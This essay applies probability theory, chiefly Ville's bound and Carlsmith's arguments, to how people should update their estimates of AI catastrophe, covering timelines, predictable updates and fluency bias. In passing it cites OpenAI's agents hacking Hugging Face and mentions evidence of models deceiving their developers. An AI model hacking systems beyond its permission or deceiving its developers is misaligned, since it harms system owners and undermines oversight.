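A rational person should give at most a 50% chance to their credence doubling, and at most a 10% chance to its growing tenfold. Ville proved a general form of this result in 1939, and *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) gives a short proof. Statisticians use the same mathematics to guard against a common abuse, in which scientists keep checking their data until a result looks significant (Balsubramani, 2020, *p-value peeking and estimating extrema*). The limit holds however often they check.

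Here is what it implies for someone who now gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance:

| Credence they might reach | Highest possible chance of ever reaching it | Chance if they would otherwise end at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 33% |
| 5% | 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 2% | 1% |

In the middle column, the person's worry either grows to exactly that level or vanishes. The last column is more realistic, since most people who never become alarmed will still have some doubt.

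So someone who puts the risk at 1% but expects the next big model to raise their estimate to 5% does not really believe 1%. Carlsmith gives a more extreme example, the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. Thorstad should therefore have seen at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of ever raising his estimate to 1%. (He also doubted that estimating the risk makes sense at all, which may matter more to him than the number.) Likewise, someone 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever coming down to 99%.

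Many researchers became much more worried in 2023, but this alone does not show that they had broken the rule. Suppose a thousand people put the risk at 1%, and each correctly saw a 10% chance that their estimate would rise to 10%. If they were all waiting for the same news, they would become alarmed together or not at all, so a thousand conversions would be a single unlikely event. Telling a sluggish forecaster from a rational one takes a long record over many questions, as Lewis (2023) points out in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, and nobody has such a record on human extinction.

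Soon after publishing his 5% estimate in 2021, Carlsmith more than doubled it, a change he should have thought less than 50% likely when he made the estimate. He considered whether new evidence might justify the increase and concluded that he had probably just been wrong. In such cases he advises saying "oops" and moving to the better number, since keeping a bad estimate for the sake of consistency only makes things worse. He also warns against taking very small numbers too seriously. Someone pressed to give the probability that the next American president will be a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰ and, a second later, one in 10⁴⁰. The second answer is ten billion times the first, but only because people cannot think precisely about such small numbers.

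### What a shorter timeline does to the risk

For most of the researchers who changed their minds, the models mainly shortened their timelines. Whether that should have made them more worried depends on which risk they had in mind.

Suppose that human-level AI is certain to arrive eventually, with a 20% chance that it comes within 20 years. Suppose also that it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, whenever it arrives, and that any catastrophe would follow soon after. The risk over the next 20 years is then 20% × 10% = 2%, and the total risk over all time is 10%. If an impressive new model raises the estimated chance of human-level AI within 20 years to 70%, the 20-year risk rises to 7%. The total risk is still 10%, because the chance of catastrophe once AI arrives hasn't changed.

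Now suppose that people need time to prepare, so that the chance of catastrophe is 30% if human-level AI comes within 20 years and 10% if it comes later. Before the impressive model, the total risk is

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%

and afterwards it is

0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% = 24%

| | 20-year risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare makes no difference | 2% → 7% | 10% → 10% |
| Less time makes catastrophe more likely | 6% → 21% | 14% → 24% |

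A new model could also raise the total by making someone surer that human-level AI will arrive at all, but for people who already took that for granted, it could raise the total only under the assumption in the second row. Bengio relied on that assumption when he reasoned that AI might come before anyone knew how to make it safe. The assumption is common among people who work on the problem. A comment on *Broad Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives it as one reason why most people should focus on the possibility that AI comes soon. The wider field does not seem to have reasoned this way, since its timeline shortened in the AI Impacts surveys while its median estimate of the danger stayed the same.

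People have both selfish and unselfish reasons to care about the 20-year risk, even if the total risk stays the same. A person who expects to live another 30 years has much more to fear from a catastrophe in 2040 than from one in 2140. And someone deciding what to work on has less time to be useful if the catastrophe would come sooner.

### When worry should rise predictably

Some people go further than the averaging rule and say that if your credence keeps moving in one direction, you should work out where it will end up and adopt that credence now. Lewis quotes a Facebook post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky complained of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" when he had changed his own view six years earlier.

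Lewis thinks this is a mistake, because the rule fixes only the average of the possible later estimates. In January 2022, forecasters gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of winning re-election as French president. Anyone who agreed should also have expected most of the coming news to favour him. Suppose good news would raise the estimate to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely, the average is still 60%, although the estimate will usually rise. People should therefore generally expect to become more confident in what they already believe.

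Carlsmith agrees, which is uncomfortable for sceptics about AI risk. Someone who thinks the danger is small should expect to grow calmer over time, and steadily growing alarm would be a warning sign. But he describes an exception, which he credits to Katja Grace. Suppose you are in a boat, and there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will tell you. You will probably see no sign and raise your estimate of the risk to 10%, even though you still expect to survive.

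A person who thinks that human-level AI is likely, and probably safe, may be in a similar position. Each year without a slump in AI research makes human-level AI more likely, so their worry should rise until they find out how dangerous it is. But the example only works if you can't hear from upstream whether the waterfall is large or small. If clues about the danger arrive early, such as a good method for controlling AI or evidence that models deceive their developers, a sceptic should still expect most of them to be reassuring.

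The exception also justifies only a small rise in worry. In the boat, worry goes from 8% to 10%, so a passenger who sees no sign and jumps to 50% must have learned something else or had the wrong number before. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* describes a similar case, in which someone expects either a catastrophe or, at some random moment, a proven way to control AI. Each year without one makes them slightly more worried, but finding one would make their worry fall sharply.

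Moods are harder to excuse. On some days Carlsmith cannot see how things will go well, and on others the whole story sounds suspiciously specific. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, provide a way to check how much of this is reasonable. They show that a rational person's beliefs move, on average, only as much as their uncertainty falls. If movement is the sum of the squared changes and uncertainty is p × (1 − p), someone at 10% has

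0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

of uncertainty to lose. A single jump from 10% to 40% counts as 0.3² = 0.09, which is as much movement as they should expect, on average, from start to finish. Changes of one percentage point count as only 0.0001 each, so it takes 900 of them to add up to the same amount. This fits the claim in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* that small weekly changes need not be irrational. Large swings from day to day are mostly noise, perhaps because, as Grace suggested to Carlsmith, people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once.

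In October 2023, one reader followed Carlsmith's advice by listing which events of the next year or so should change their mind. In *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, the reader expected progress in AI agents to be frightening and tried to account for that fear in advance. The reader would become slightly more confident in short timelines if Google's upcoming Gemini model turned out much better than GPT-4. They also worried that having such a list might make it harder to respond properly to unforeseen events.

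### The defence of those who waited

People who became worried in 2023 can reply that they had not foreseen the models. Carlsmith accepts this defence where it is true, and there is written evidence that it is true for several of them. A month after ChatGPT came out, Bengio was still arguing that scaling would not be enough. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4, notes that since 2017 AI had moved faster than most people expected.

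The rule also shows how surprised they needed to be. Today's credence must already include the catastrophes that would follow a given event, so

credence after the event ≤ (credence before) / (probability of the event)

If someone put the risk from AI at 1% and the chance of a model as good as GPT-4 by 2023 at 50%, seeing GPT-4 could justify raising their estimate of the risk to 2% at most. It could justify a rise to 10% only if they had given such a model no more than a 10% chance. Alex Irpan had taken fast progress seriously since 2020, so he had little reason to be alarmed by GPT-4, and he showed little alarm.

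In 2023 Bengio said he had revised his estimate of when superhuman AI would arrive from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. If we roughly treat both as 90% ranges, with the remaining 10% split evenly between earlier and later dates, his credence that it would arrive within 20 years rose from 5% to 95%. Before the change, he should have seen at most a 1 in 19 chance that his credence would ever rise 19-fold. He may have seen very surprising evidence, but it is more plausible that at least one of the ranges was too narrow.

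I think it was reasonable for most researchers to be so surprised before 2020, because few then had good evidence that larger networks would learn to reason.

The case for having waited is weaker for someone who was still surprised in late 2022. By then the scaling laws and GPT-3 had been public for more than two years, although neither showed exactly which abilities would come next. Some people had also treated not knowing when advanced AI would arrive as a reason to relax. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* objects that if you have no idea when something will happen, it may happen soon.

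Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning systems, regrets this kind of calm. Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, recalls a dinner that OpenAI held in San Francisco in 2019 to discuss GPT-2. He went as Google's representative, intending to argue that OpenAI was being unreasonably cautious. He now thinks he was right only because GPT-2 was too incompetent to hurt anyone, and that the people who worried about later tools had a point. He had judged GPT-2 without considering where the technology was going. By 2025, when he was moving from Google to Anthropic, he was worried about automated fraud, mass surveillance and unemployment, and he regarded extinction as further along the same scale.

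Carlsmith counts expert alarm, such as open letters and resignations, as evidence that could reasonably change someone's mind, but he asks how unlikely it had seemed beforehand. If a person thought there was a 30% chance that leading experts would become alarmed, and that this would raise their own estimate of the risk from AI to 10%, their estimate should already have been at least 3%.

But experts who rely on the same facts do not provide independent evidence. A commenter on *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* adds that someone who counted each expert's opinion separately may need to move back toward their earlier view. Another commenter had become slightly less worried after seeing everyone else "finally freaking out", which makes sense if frightened people are more likely to do something about the danger.

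Carlsmith's argument is about belief, so it doesn't settle when to change jobs. Aaronson could have been as worried in 2010 as he should have been and still waited until he saw a problem he could work on. In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, the blogger Scott Alexander similarly distinguishes an event's effect on beliefs from its effect on coordination. He imagines someone who thinks there is roughly a 20% chance per decade that a laboratory leak will cause a pandemic. Proof that Covid came from a laboratory should raise this to only 27.5%, and anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably want to ban it at 20%. But he thinks such events matter a great deal for coordination, because people who already cared can suddenly expect others to join them. A researcher who was privately worried about AI in 2021 learned less from ChatGPT about the danger than about which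 people might now listen.

The later change in opinion doesn't prove that the early worriers had reasoned better, either. Lewis imagines ten events that are each 90% likely. One forecaster gives each of them 90%, another gives 99%, and nine of them happen. The second forecaster looks ahead of the crowd on those nine, but she scores worse on a standard measure of error, 0.196 against 0.180, because she was more confident about the one that didn't happen. Yudkowsky and David Krueger were early on one very large question, and a single question can't show whether they had better judgment or were just more confident.

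### Gut feeling and fluent language

The argument for worrying in advance assumes that your future feelings will be worth trusting. Carlsmith usually trusts his, because his future self will have seen more. He writes that a journalist may have the right number of casualties without knowing, as a soldier on the ground does, what a casualty is. He makes an exception for known biases. Someone with a phobia of flying can predict that they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, but this gives them no reason to think so today. He also insists that if he meets a very advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected, he should take that seriously too.

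Philosophers have studied such exceptions. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, argues that the averaging rule applies only to people who are certain that they will respond rationally to true evidence. One counterexample the paper discusses is a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Another is Persi, a magician so eloquent that he can convince you that he knows how a coin has landed. Even if you know in advance that he will persuade you, that is no reason to believe him now.

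A sceptic can say that ChatGPT is another Persi. Until recently, only people could hold a fluent conversation, so people readily assume that a fluent machine has a person's other abilities too. If ChatGPT would have seemed intelligent whether or not dangerous AI was close, the impression is very weak evidence that it is close. Suppose that ChatGPT had a 95% chance of impressing someone if dangerous AI was close, and a 90% chance if it was not. Being impressed should then multiply their odds by 95/90, or about 1.06, which raises a credence of 10% to about 10.5%.

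This objection was strong in the winter of 2022 to 2023. ChatGPT's underlying model was not new, and its developers had trained it to give answers that people liked. Carlsmith had reacted strongly to a human-sounding voice, which is little evidence of what a system can do. He warns that it would be a similar mistake to become much surer that AIs are sentient once they have charming human faces, when everyone can already predict that they will have them.

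But there was always evidence besides fluency. GPT-3 could solve three-digit addition problems, almost none of which appeared in its training data, and Bengio began by looking for ChatGPT's failures. By 2026 much of the best evidence does not depend on anyone's impression of a conversation. Language models complete long programming tasks, and whether a program passes its tests does not depend on how well the model describes it. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which they could not have done just by writing well. Even Yann LeCun, who still calls language models a dead end, makes an exception for mathematics and software.

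So the objection has held up badly as a claim that fluent models had little real ability. It is still a good reason for caution when nobody can easily check the answer, as when a chatbot describes its own feelings or gives confident advice about the distant future. It also has little to do with misalignment, since a system can be extremely capable without pursuing anything harmful, and a capable system may be dangerous even if it writes badly. Nor do the abilities of AI systems in 2026 show that everyone who was frightened in 2022 had good reasons. Someone frightened only by ChatGPT's fluency was right for the wrong reasons, as Carlini was at the dinner in 2019.
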